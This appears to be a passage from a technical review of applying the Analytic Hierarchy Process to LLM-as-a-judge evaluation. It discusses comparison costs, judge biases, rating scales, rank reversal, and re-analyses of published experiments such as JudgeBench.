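| Answer $i$ is slightly better | 3 |
| Almost the same | 1 |
| Answer $j$ is slightly better | 1/3 |
| Answer $j$ is better | 1/5 |

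With 80 answers, each criterion gets an 80-by-80 matrix. As in ordinary AHP, the eigenvector of each matrix gives the answers' scores on that criterion, and a weighted sum across the criteria gives the final scores.

The formula printed in the paper appears to swap the last two values, giving 1/3 when $j$ is better and 1/5 when $j$ is only slightly better. This is probably a misprint, but it would affect the scores if the program made the same swap. For two answers with entries $a_{12}$ and $a_{21}$, the eigenvector gives scores in the ratio $\sqrt{a_{12}/a_{21}}$. With the printed values, this ratio is $\sqrt{5\times3}=3.87$ for "better" and $\sqrt{3\times5}=3.87$ for "slightly better", so the scores would no longer reflect the judge's distinction between the two.

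With many answers, the method works rather like a league table. If scores come from the geometric mean instead of the eigenvector, the logarithm of an answer's score is its average points per comparison. A clear win earns $\ln 5=1.61$ points, a narrow win earns $\ln 3=1.10$, and a draw earns none. Losses subtract the same amounts. A narrow win therefore counts for about two thirds as much as a clear one. The eigenvector also gives more credit for beating strong answers.

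In AHP's other version, the ratings mode, the user traditionally compares grades instead of options. Suppose "excellent" is 3 times as good as "good" and 5 times as good as "poor", and "good" is 3 times as good as "poor". These are the same numbers as in the burn matrix, so the priorities are again 0.637, 0.258 and 0.105. Dividing them by the largest makes "excellent" worth 1, "good" 0.41 and "poor" 0.16. If the judge rates burn answer A poor on correctness and excellent on the other two criteria, A's total is 0.47. If it rates B excellent on correctness, poor on completeness and good on clarity, B's total is 0.72.

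Most systems with an LLM judge skip the comparison of grades and use the judge's numbers as they are. This assumes, without checking, that the step from 1 to 2 is equal to the step from 4 to 5.

| System | How the judge assesses answers | Where the weights come from |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Compares pairs under each criterion | The model's ranking of the criteria |
| Xie and colleagues | Scores each correction on each criterion | The model's comparisons |
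| Yang and colleagues | Gives yes-or-no verdicts on each criterion | The model's comparisons |
| UniScore, from *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* | Scores each text on each criterion | Data |
| He and colleagues | Probably scores each answer on each criterion | The model's comparisons |

The entry for He and colleagues is an inference, because they do not explain how the judge scores an answer on a criterion. They describe a comparison matrix only for the criteria and test scales of 1–5 and 1–10, which suggests ratings. Park and Saniga also seem to use ratings. Their model assesses ten synthetic vendor proposals on criteria whose weights a procurement specialist refined, and they average repeated assessments.

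Most systems called AHP therefore do not compare answers, so results for Lu and colleagues' method may not apply to them.

### What comparing costs

With $k$ criteria and $n$ answers, full AHP needs $kn(n-1)/2$ comparisons of answers. For ten criteria and 80 answers, that is $10\times80\times79/2=31{,}600$ calls to the model, compared with 80 for direct scoring. The table is for ten criteria and one request per judgement, and excludes the calls that choose and weight the criteria.

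| Method | Calls | 2 answers | 80 answers | To add an 81st |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AHP | $kn(n-1)/2$ | 10 | 31,600 | 800 |
| A rating on each criterion | $kn$ | 20 | 800 | 10 |
| Plain pairwise comparison | $n(n-1)/2$ | 1 | 3,160 | 80 |
| Direct scoring | $n$ | 2 | 80 | 1 |

Comparing two answers takes half as many calls as rating them. With three answers, both methods take the same number of calls, and with more than three, the number needed for comparing grows much faster.

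Lu and colleagues estimate about 300 input tokens per comparison, or 9.4 million for each set of 80 answers. At the prices they quote, this costs about $28 with GPT-3.5 and $47 with GPT-4o. They consider that affordable, and it is for a single question, but a benchmark with 500 questions and 80 competing models would need 15.8 million calls.

Skipping some of the comparisons reduces the number of calls. The least-squares method described earlier for repairing matrices still works if the sum includes only the pairs that the judge has compared, as long as a chain of comparisons links every answer to every other. If each of the 80 answers is compared with ten others, there are 400 pairs per criterion and 4,000 calls in total, an eighth of the full number. Using fewer comparisons also makes the scores noisier. If the judge's errors are independent, the random error in a score based on 10 comparisons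 is about 2.8 times as large as in one based on 79.

He and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce computation in future work. One is to compare only the most important pairs of criteria. This would remove few comparisons from a method like Lu and colleagues', since ten criteria have only 45 pairs. The other is a cascade, in which the judge first gives direct scores and the AHP procedure runs only when confidence is low or the stakes are high. An evaluator who only wants the best of 80 answers could score them all directly and then compare the top ten under each criterion, which takes 80 + 450 = 530 calls. However, direct scoring might eliminate the best answer in the first round.

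### What influences a judge that compares

Comparing answers in pairs might be worth the extra work if it made the verdicts more accurate. Plain pairwise comparison beat direct scoring in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but other research has found serious weaknesses in comparing.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily superficial features sway a judge. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with chatbots, and recorded which answer each judge preferred. Then they had a model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering to the user, and asked the judge again. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the preference flipped.

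| Judge | Separate scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9 | 32.3 |

The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect on average, and the larger models were not consistently less affected. Some of the flips may have been justified, because a longer version of an open-ended answer may be better than the original.

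Another of their tests avoids this problem. The judges had to assess only whether an answer followed formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. A program confirmed that both answers followed all the instructions, so the right verdict was a tie. The judges gave the two answers identical scores in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, but when they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent, although the prompt offered that option.

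Separate scores look much better here, but partly because they are coarse. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never flip, and it would get every true tie right. The same coarseness can hide real differences, which may be why comparing answers did better in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Comparing answers makes a judge more sensitive to all differences, including irrelevant ones.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar pattern with two small OpenAI models. On a 10-point scale, the average gap between two answers was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher than the other. When the same judges had to pick a winner, their choice changed from run to run on many questions with almost no gap. However, the test statistics imply that only about 13 questions for one judge and 24 for the other had any gap at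 all, and samples this small could miss a modest real difference.

A judge's scores can also contradict its choices between answers. *TrustJudge* (2025) found such contradictions in 23.3 per cent of cases with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, and its own method reduced the rate to 14.9 per cent. Scoring some answers and comparing others may therefore give inconsistent results.

Comparing pairs introduces position bias, which was strong enough in GPT models that Tripathi and colleagues cite it as one reason for leaving them out of a test. In AHP, this bias can build up across comparisons. Suppose an evaluator numbers 80 equally good answers and always shows the lower number first, and the judge rates whichever answer comes first 1.5 times as good as the other. Answer 1 then comes first in all 79 of its comparisons and answer 80 in none. With the geometric mean, answer 1 scores 2.2 times as high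 as answer 80. Adding criteria doesn't help, because the same bias affects all of them. Showing each pair in a random order spreads the bias evenly and requires no extra comparisons. Asking in both orders and averaging the results also removes most of the bias from each comparison.

Assertive wording is harder to deal with, because changing the order of the answers doesn't remove it. Narrow criteria may offer some protection. Tone is less likely to sway a judge asked "Does the answer tell the user to apply ice?" than one asked "Which answer is more correct?"

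### Choosing a rating scale

Ratings avoid most of these problems but require choosing a scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement between the average human and average model scores using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 if the two are always identical. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

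This is the main evidence for the advice to use a 0–5 scale, and it is fairly weak. The best scale varied by benchmark. On MT-Bench, the benchmark closest to everyday judging of chatbots, 0–10 did best (0.570 against 0.517 for 0–5). Each benchmark had only 25 items, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The poor overall result for 0–10 may also reflect the human raters more than the models. The six male students agreed with each other much less on 0–10 than on 0–5 (0.836 against 0.904), and their agreement with the models fell most. The six female students agreed with each other equally well on both scales.

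The ICC also measures how closely the judge's scores match people's scores, not just whether the rankings agree, and many evaluators don't need this. If people give three answers 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the ranking is identical but the ICC is only 0.67. This penalty is fair if 3 is the pass mark, but irrelevant if the evaluator only needs to find the best answer.

He and colleagues measured whether the judge picked the better answer. They write that the 1–5 scale was generally slightly more accurate than 1–10, but in their direct-scoring results three of the four judges did better on 1–10, by 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points, and only the weakest did better on 1–5. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, tried five ranges from 1–3 to 1–100 on 30 combinations of dataset and small judge model. Each range was best for at least one combination, so there is probably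 no best scale for all purposes.

Some scales are clearly bad, though. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on thirteen scales and converted the results to a 0–100 range. On the other twelve scales, 14.2 per cent of scores differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 scale. Scores on the ordinary 0–10 scale differed this much for 5 per cent of answers in mathematics and 20 per cent in following instructions.

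The worst scales had odd limits. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave 7.0 in 58.5 per cent of cases, presumably because it is a round number near the top. That converts to only 80 out of 100, whereas the same judge usually gave full marks on the 0–5 scale. Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer reduced the share of large differences from 64.8 to 3.2 per cent on mathematics problems, but only from 97.1 to 71.6 per cent on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests. A system that rescales scores for each criterion could produce such a scale by accident, though few people would choose one.

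Kim and colleagues did not test which of the thirteen scales was most accurate, but they report that on the 0–5 scale the judge gave the top score in 78.9 per cent of cases. If two answers each had that chance of full marks, independently of each other, they would tie at the top 62 per cent of the time. A scale can therefore be nearly useless for telling good answers apart even when the judge's scores on it agree well with people's.

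One remedy is to use the judge's probabilities for all the possible scores instead of the single score it prints. If $p(s)$ is the probability of score $s$, the expected score is

$$\bar s=\sum_s s\,p(s).$$

Suppose a judge's most likely score for each of two answers is 4, with a probability of 0.6. The first answer has a probability of 0.3 for a 5 and 0.1 for a 3, while the second has 0.1 for a 5 and 0.3 for a 3. The judge prints a 4 for both, but their expected scores are 4.2 and 3.8. Liu and colleagues found that expected scores agreed better with human ratings than printed scores did in most of their tests. Some providers don't reveal these probabilities, in which case averaging the scores from repeated runs is a rougher substitute.

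The most important step in scoring for AHP is to use the same scale for every criterion, with a written description of what earns the top score. Otherwise the scale can change a criterion's influence even when its weight stays the same. If labelled answers are available, it is worth trying two or three scales on some of them and keeping the best. Liu and colleagues found that settings chosen this way did better on new data than always using 1–5 or 1–10.

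### How adding an answer can reverse the order

In full AHP, an answer's share on a criterion depends on all the other answers, because the shares have to add up to 1. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed in 1983 that this can change the winner. In their example, three options have the following values on three equally weighted criteria:

| Criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 9 | 1 |
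| Second | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 8 | 9 | 1 |

On the first criterion the values add up to 11, so A, B and C get shares of 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. Averaging the shares across all three criteria gives 0.470 for B, 0.451 for A and 0.079 for C, so B ranks first.

Adding an exact copy of B puts A ahead, 0.365 to 0.289, even though A and B haven't changed and every comparison is still perfectly consistent. This is called rank reversal. It happens because B and its copy are both strong on the first criterion, so B's share there falls from 0.82 to 0.45. A is strong on the second criterion, where the copy is weak, so A's share there falls only from 0.82 to 0.75.

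Belton and Gear proposed dividing each value by the best value on that criterion instead of by the total. On the first criterion, A then gets 1/9 and B gets 1, whether or not the copy is included.

| | A | B | Copy of B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the total, without the copy | 0.451 | 0.470 | – | 0.079 |
| Shares of the total, with the copy | 0.365 | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.057 |
| Divided by the best, without the copy | 0.667 | 0.704 | – | 0.111 |
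| Divided by the best, with the copy | 0.667 | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.111 |

This prevents reversals caused by copies, but not all reversals. Suppose the new option is twice as good as B on the first criterion, with a value of 18, and has a value of 1 on the other two. It doesn't come close to winning, but it halves B's score on the first criterion, so A now leads B by 0.648 to 0.537. If the new option is replaced with a worse one that isn't the best on any criterion, B leads again.

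Saaty argued that a copy of an option can be a good reason to change one's mind, because people value things partly for being rare. A shopper may stop loving a hat when she sees a whole rack of them. He kept the original version for such choices and accepted division by the best value, which he called the ideal mode, for choices where only the qualities of each option matter. Critics answered that if rarity matters, it should be a criterion with its own weight, not a side effect of the arithmetic. They also objected that when the shares on a criterion have to add up to 1, its weight applies to the total value of all the options. Adding an option therefore changes what the weights mean, so they should be set again.

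The critics seem to be right about judging answers, whether or not they are right about hats. The correct treatment for a burn doesn't become less correct when a second model also recommends it, but AHP with shares scores it as if it did. In the burn example, B beat A by 0.547 to 0.453. If a third model gives the same short answer as B, the shares on correctness become 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, and the totals are 0.338 for A and 0.331 for each of the other two. A, which recommends ice, now wins because two models got the treatment right. With division by the best value, B still beats A, by 0.72 to 0.58.

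This matters for leaderboards to which people keep adding models, because models often give very similar answers, especially when one is a new version of another. Under AHP with shares, a group of similar models would lower each other's scores on whatever they do well. A developer could exploit this by entering several copies of a rival's model under other names.

Direct scoring and ratings avoid the problem, provided that the judge sees one answer at a time and the evaluator divides by a fixed number, such as the top of the scale, and not by the best score so far. Another option is to multiply instead of adding. If $v_k(x)$ is the value of option $x$ on criterion $k$, the weighted product is

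$$P(x)=\prod_k v_k(x)^{w_k}.$$

In Belton and Gear's example this gives $\sqrt[3]{1\times9\times8}=4.16$ for A and $\sqrt[3]{9\times1\times9}=4.33$ for B. Rescaling all the values on a criterion multiplies every product by the same factor, so adding an alternative cannot change the order of A and B by changing the total or the maximum.

Even the weighted product is only sure to preserve the order of existing models if their values stay the same when a new model is added. If an LLM judge compares answers inconsistently, the new model can change those values. For example, if model A beats the new model easily and model B beats it only narrowly, A's values rise relative to B's, which can change their order. To find out how fragile a ranking is, an evaluator can leave out each model in turn and recalculate the order of the rest, which requires no new calls to the judge.

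### When style makes up for a false answer

A weighted sum allows compensation: a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. This is often what people want, since a slightly less complete answer may well be better if it is much clearer. But it also means that a false answer can get a higher total than a true one because its style is better.

Suppose the judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 and uses the burn weights, which are 0.637 for correctness and 0.363 for completeness and clarity together. A 10-point lead on both completeness and clarity adds 3.63 to the total, as much as 5.7 points of correctness. An answer that scores 2 for correctness and 10 for the other two criteria gets 4.90, so it beats one that scores 6 for correctness and 2 for the others, which gets 4.55. The real gap in correctness could be even larger, because the judge may have been too generous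 to the first answer. Li and colleagues cite research that found LLM judges put fluent style above factual accuracy.

Raising the weight of correctness reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and it makes the other criteria almost irrelevant when all the answers are correct. Multiplying scores penalizes very low ones more heavily than adding does, but it doesn't always prevent the problem either. With equal weights, the burn answer that recommends ice wins whether the scores are added or multiplied.

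A minimum requirement deals with the problem directly. If $s_1(x)$ is the score for correctness and $t$ is the lowest acceptable score, the final score is

$$S(x)=\begin{cases}\sum_k w_k s_k(x) & \text{if } s_1(x)\ge t,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $t=5$, the stylish but false answer drops from 4.90 to 0, and the plain one wins with 4.55. The false answer would lose under any choice of weights. Among answers that meet the requirement, a high score on one criterion can still make up for a low score on another.

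Such a rule doesn't fit naturally into full AHP, because AHP's shares are relative. A correctness share of 0.75 may belong to a good answer or to the less dangerous of two dangerous ones. The judge therefore needs to check each answer separately, with a rating or a yes-or-no question such as "Could following this advice injure the user?" If every answer fails, the evaluator can report that none is acceptable, which it couldn't determine from comparisons alone.

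The drawback is that a single mistake by the judge can eliminate a good answer. Suppose the check catches 90 per cent of dangerous answers and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of safe ones. If 20 of 1,000 answers are dangerous, it will reject 18 of them along with 49 safe ones, so nearly three quarters of the rejections will be wrong. It is better to reserve minimum requirements for a few serious faults, phrase them narrowly, and have a person look at the rejected answers if there aren't too many.

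It also makes sense to run the check before any comparisons. If 20 of 80 answers fail, full AHP on the remaining 60 takes 17,700 comparisons instead of 31,600. Under AHP with shares, running the check first can also affect which acceptable answer wins, because a rejected answer left in the matrices still takes a share on every criterion.

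## Experiments that compare AHP with direct scoring

Three studies ran AHP and a simpler method on the same material with the same models. AHP usually did better, but often by a small margin, and for some models it did much worse. How the studies count ties may explain part of its lead.

### Essays and practical ideas

Lu and colleagues published the earliest of the three in 2024. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, which are now several generations old, and four questions with 80 human answers each. Two questions asked for essays, on part-time jobs and on banning smoking in restaurants, and the standard for comparison was the writer's level of English. The other two asked for practical ideas for reducing lateness at team meetings and for preventing cheating in exams, and crowdsourced workers ranked those answers.

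The table gives the concordance index, in per cent, for direct scoring on a scale of 0 to 100, pairwise comparison without criteria, and AHP with ten criteria.

| Question | Judge | Direct scoring | Plain comparison | AHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time jobs | GPT-3.5 | 41.3 | 64.7 | 69.1 |
| Part-time jobs | GPT-4 | 44.1 | 66.9 | 72.6 |
| Smoking | GPT-3.5 | 51.7 | 75.3 | 78.6 |
| Smoking | GPT-4 | 57.6 | 76.0 | 79.1 |
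| Meetings | GPT-3.5 | 36.8 | 62.9 | 61.3 |
| Meetings | GPT-4 | 50.6 | 65.3 | 65.4 |
| Cheating | GPT-3.5 | 45.3 | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| Cheating | GPT-4 | 49.6 | 61.6 | 72.6 |

Most of AHP's lead over direct scoring comes from comparing answers, which doesn't require criteria. On the part-time job essays, GPT-4 gained 22.8 points when it compared answers instead of scoring them, and another 5.7 when it compared them under ten criteria. Across all eight rows, comparing added 19.0 points on average and the criteria added 4.2. The effect of the criteria ranged from a gain of 11.0 points for GPT-4 on the cheating dataset to a loss of 1.6 for GPT-3.5 on the meetings dataset.

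Lu and colleagues also calculated the index using only pairs that clearly differed, which were essays at least two levels of English apart or ideas at least 20 places apart in the human ranking. Using criteria added 5.7 points on average for these pairs. With GPT-4, it added 16.3 points on cheating and nothing on smoking, where plain comparison already scored 86.9.

They did not test scoring each answer separately on each criterion, so their results can't show whether criteria help a judge that reads one answer at a time.

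### How ties lower the direct scores

In five of the eight rows, direct scoring has an index below 50, the average for random guessing without ties. GPT-4 is unlikely to be worse than chance at recognising good English, so these scores are probably low because the index counts ties as errors.

A judge that ties on 40 per cent of pairs and gets 69 per cent of the rest right has an index of 41. On the part-time job essays, GPT-3.5 got almost exactly 41 with direct scoring and 69 with AHP. Direct scoring could therefore have been as accurate as AHP on the pairs where it gave two different scores. For GPT-4 on the same essays, a tie rate of 39 per cent would be enough to explain the whole gap between 44.1 with direct scoring and 72.6 with AHP.

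Lu and colleagues don't report how often scores tied, but they show that both models gave most answers middling to high scores. Ties are common even on a 100-point scale if the judge uses only a few values. For example, if a judge gave 50 per cent of answers a score of 85, 30 per cent a score of 80 and 20 per cent a score of 75, it would tie on 38 per cent of random pairs.

The problem is worse for two other methods in the study, which assign each answer to one of four levels. When GPT-4 was given two sample essays for each level, its index on the smoking essays was only 10.4. It must have put both essays at the same level in roughly 80 to 90 per cent of pairs, unless it did worse than chance on the rest. When it was given the official descriptions of the levels of English instead, it put nearly all the part-time job essays at the same level.

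Ties are a drawback for anyone who needs a complete ranking, but they show that the scale is too coarse or that the judge uses too little of it, and there are remedies that take less computation than 31,600 comparisons. If GPT-4 did tie on 39 per cent of the part-time job pairs, breaking those ties at random would raise its index from 44.1 to about 64. Plain comparison would then lead by 3 points instead of 23, and AHP by 9 instead of 28. *TrustJudge* also attributes contradictions between a judge's scores and its choices partly to information lost in coarse ratings.

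### Ten verdicts for every pair

Ties explain little of the difference between plain comparison and AHP, because the judges almost never called two answers equal. But AHP averaged ten verdicts for each pair instead of using one, which could have given it better results regardless of the criteria.

The judge also saw each pair only once under each criterion, in a single order. Lu and colleagues report how often it chose each side, and some of the results are lopsided:

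| Question | Judge | Chose second answer, plain comparison | Chose second answer, AHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | GPT-3.5 | 75.5% | 50.1% |
| Cheating | GPT-4 | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Smoking | GPT-3.5 | 57.6% | 37.6% |
| Meetings | GPT-4 | 57.3% | 42.5% |

On the same smoking essays, GPT-3.5 favoured the second essay without criteria and the first with them, so at least one of these preferences probably reflects position bias. Such a bias limits a judge's accuracy. If the better answer comes second half the time, a judge that picks the second answer 75.5 per cent of the time can be right on at most 74.5 per cent of pairs.

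On the cheating question, GPT-3.5 no longer showed this preference when it used criteria, and AHP beat plain comparison by 7.4 points, AHP's largest gain with that model. Some of that gain may therefore come from weaker position bias, which an evaluator can also reduce by swapping the order of the answers. Weaker position bias doesn't explain the 11.0-point gain with GPT-4, which chose the second answer equally often under both methods.

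All 2,400 usable pairs of part-time job essays come from the same 80 essays, so the study is smaller than the number of pairs makes it look. For a ranking of 80 answers with an index of about 70, a standard approximation gives a standard error of roughly 3 points. A gap of 22.8 points is far too large to be due to chance, but a gap of 5.7 points could be.

The experiment also used only four questions, which is too few to be sure that the criteria helped, though they probably did. Averaged over the two judges, the criteria raised the index by 5.1 points on part-time jobs, 3.2 on smoking and 9.2 on cheating, and lowered it by 0.8 on meetings. Treating these as a sample of possible questions gives a 95 per cent interval of about −2 to 11 points for the average gain.

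### How JudgeBench works

He and colleagues tested newer models on JudgeBench, where the judge has to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, describe how they made the pairs:

1. They collected difficult questions that a program can mark, including college exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming tasks.
2. They had one strong model, GPT-4o, answer each question several times, and marked the answers.
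3. They kept only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and paired a right answer with a wrong one.
4. They had another model check the marking and removed answers on which it disagreed with the program. These were mostly correct answers in an unexpected format.

Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so they are similar in style and the judge can't simply prefer one model's writing. The GPT-4o set has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. He et al. also used 270 pairs of answers from Claude models. When Tan et al. published the benchmark, many strong models, including GPT-4o, judged only slightly better than random guessing.

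For judges that compare answers, Tan and colleagues run each pair in both orders. They count the judge as correct if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie once. Contradictory verdicts and two ties count as errors.

JudgeBench is a slightly odd test for AHP because one criterion, correctness, decides every pair. Tan and colleagues argue that a judge should consider style only if both answers follow the instructions and are correct. But in AHP's weighted sum, good style can make up for an error. The ideal weights for JudgeBench would put everything on correctness, and a criterion such as clarity could help only by breaking ties or prompting the judge to read more carefully. If AHP does well here, its separate steps may help a judge find mistakes, but the result would be only weak evidence that its weights balance several qualities sensibly.

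### Results on JudgeBench

The table shows the percentage accuracy on all 620 pairs, using scores from 1 to 10. I combined the results for the two sets of pairs where necessary. The last column is for DualJudge, which combines the direct score with an AHP score, in this case from ordinary AHP.

| Judge | Direct scoring | Ordinary AHP | Fuzzy AHP | DualJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8 | 74.5 | 75.4 | 77.0 |
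| gpt-oss-120b | 75.8 | 80.5 | 81.0 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7 | 81.4 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 87.4 | 83.7 | 85.5 | 87.2 |

For gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, fuzzy AHP gained 5.5 points over direct scoring. DualJudge with fuzzy AHP gained 7.8 points and reached 77.6 per cent. For Qwen3.5-35B, the most accurate judge, direct scoring was better than every alternative.

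In He and colleagues' experiments, ordinary AHP did worse than direct scoring with both Qwen models, and fuzzy AHP did worse with the larger one. These results contradict their abstract, where they write that both forms of AHP consistently outperform direct scoring across model sizes and both sets of pairs.

They also say that AHP helps most in fields that depend on logic, but with Qwen3.5-35B on the GPT-4o pairs, fuzzy AHP lowered accuracy from 89.3 to 83.9 per cent in mathematics, from 93.9 to 89.8 in reasoning and from 92.9 to 88.1 in programming. On the Claude programming pairs, it raised accuracy from 77.4 to 87.1. Many of these changes involve only a few pairs. The largest gain they highlight, 11.9 points for DualJudge with gpt-oss-20b in programming, comes from five pairs out of 42. Subjects such as law and history have 11 pairs in each set, so one pair changes accuracy by 9.1 points.

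He and colleagues conclude that weaker judges benefit most. The table fits that conclusion, but the results also split by model family. Both gpt-oss models gained about 5 points from fuzzy AHP, while both Qwen models gained little or lost points. Size doesn't explain the split, since gpt-oss-120b is much larger than either Qwen model and gained almost as much as gpt-oss-20b. With four judges from two families, the study can't separate a judge's ability from other differences between the families.

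The effect of fuzzy AHP also depends on the scale. On a 1–5 scale, gpt-oss-120b gains 3.2 points instead of 5.2, and Qwen3.5-35B gains 0.5 points instead of losing 1.9. Kim and colleagues, whose judges included both gpt-oss models, found that stronger and larger judges are generally less sensitive to the scale.

*CriterAlign* (2026), which studies people's preferences between pieces of code, also reports that scoring each answer separately on explicit criteria can do worse than a single verdict from a strong judge. To fix this, it compares the two answers directly under each criterion, as classic AHP does.

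With 620 pairs, an accuracy of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, and an accuracy of 87 per cent has a margin of about 2.6 points. Comparing two methods on the same pairs is usually more precise. If the methods disagreed on a fifth of the pairs, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. The 5.5-point gain for gpt-oss-20b would then be about three standard errors, which is good evidence of a real difference. The 1.9-point loss for Qwen3.5-35B would be only about one standard error, so it may be due to chance.

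### Tied scores on JudgeBench

Even a real difference in accuracy may not mean better judgement, because direct scores can tie on JudgeBench too, and He and colleagues don't say how they counted ties when they calculated accuracy. In the example they use to illustrate their method, the two answers got equal direct scores, but both kinds of AHP favoured answer A.

Ties in direct scoring probably counted as errors, or were decided by a rule such as "the first answer wins". In subjects with 11 pairs, every accuracy for direct scoring is a whole number of elevenths. If ties had earned half a point, some subjects would almost certainly show values such as 6.5 out of 11, or 59.1 per cent.

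If ties in direct scoring counted as errors, a tie rate of 11 per cent would be enough to explain the whole gain from fuzzy AHP with gpt-oss-20b. Breaking the ties at random would get half of those pairs right and raise direct scoring by 5.5 points. That tie rate is quite plausible, because a judge that can't find the mistake in the wrong answer may well give both answers full marks.

A smaller oddity is that Qwen3.5-35B's direct-scoring accuracy on the Claude pairs, 85.8 per cent, doesn't match a whole number of correct verdicts out of 270. With 231 correct it would be 85.6 per cent, and with 232 it would be 85.9. Perhaps a few pairs dropped out because the model gave no usable score.

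### How DualJudge combines two scores

DualJudge had the highest accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of judge and scale. He and colleagues describe it in two ways that don't agree. Their introduction says that it simply averages the direct score and the AHP score, while their methods section gives this formula:

$$S_{\text{final}}=\alpha S_{\text{AHP}}+(1-\alpha)S_{\text{direct}},\qquad \alpha=e^{-7\,CR}.$$

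The lower the consistency ratio (CR) of the criteria comparisons, the more the AHP score counts:

| CR | Weight of AHP score | Weight of direct score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The formula gives the direct score no weight when the comparisons are perfectly consistent, which is strange for a method meant to combine two kinds of judgement. For example, the direct score would have no influence if the judge called all the criteria equally important, but would have some if the judge compared them carefully and was slightly inconsistent.

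The formula and simple averaging can also rank answers differently. Suppose the direct scores are 0.8 for answer A and 0.6 for answer B, and the AHP scores are 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B. Simple averaging gives A 0.70 and B 0.65, so A ranks first. With a CR of 0.03, as in the burn example, the formula gives A 0.64 and B 0.68, so B ranks first. The formula and simple averaging give the same scores only when the CR is about 0.099.

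It is therefore unclear whether the DualJudge results come from simple averaging, which doesn't use the consistency ratio, or from the formula. Even if they come from the formula, they don't show that the ratio helps, because He and colleagues don't compare the formula with a fixed weight.

A simpler explanation for the gain is that averaging two imperfect scores cancels some of their errors. Averaging two direct scores from separate runs might do the same, but the study doesn't include that comparison. DualJudge also uses the AHP score to break ties between direct scores.

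### AHP on legal questions

*Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) is less directly about LLM judges. Its models answer legal questions instead of grading texts, and the answer options take the place of the responses. The main test uses 60 questions from LEGAL-AHP, 15 of each of four types:

- which of five categories a trademark belongs to
- whether a judge's conduct is ethical, with yes or no as the answer
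- which of two bodies of law governs a contract
- which of seven functions a paragraph has in a court decision

In the baseline, the model sees five to eight solved examples and answers directly. The four AHP versions use the same examples. "AHP instructions" puts all the steps in one prompt. The single-agent version takes three steps in one conversation. The manual version gives four agents fixed roles, such as choosing criteria or setting weights. In the automatic version, a coordinating agent creates the other agents. The researchers tried the automatic version only with the two models that had the best baseline results. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

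| Model | Direct answer | AHP instructions | Single agent | Manual agents | Automatic agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68.3 | 66.7 | 43.3 | 36.7 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.3 | 53.3 | 43.3 | 66.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.3 | 78.3 | 70.0 | 61.7 | 81.7 |

GPT-4o-mini did better with two of the four versions of AHP than without AHP. The other three models did worse with every version they were tested with.

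With 60 questions, an accuracy of about 75 per cent has a margin of error of 11 points. GPT-4o-mini improved from 73.3 to 78.3 per cent, which is only three more correct answers. It got six more right on judicial ethics and court decisions, and three fewer on trademarks and contracts. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about half the time.

The automatic agents got five more questions right overall, all of them on court decisions, where correct answers rose from 7 to 12 out of 15. This is more promising, but it could still be chance, especially since it is the best result from four AHP versions. Mistral's fall from 41 correct answers to 22 is far too large to be chance.

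The reported figures also don't show how much the answers varied between runs. The researchers used a temperature of 0.7, at which a model's answers normally vary, and say that they averaged three runs. Yet for every type of question, each accuracy corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 15. Averages of three runs would often fall between whole numbers.

A second test compares the models' answers with those of the human annotators instead of the original answer key. GPT-4o-mini matched the annotators on 80.0 per cent of questions with AHP instructions but 69.3 per cent with the automatic agents, which had done best on the original key. These percentages are consistent with 75 questions rather than 60, and there is no baseline without AHP, so we can't tell from them whether AHP brought the model closer to the annotators.

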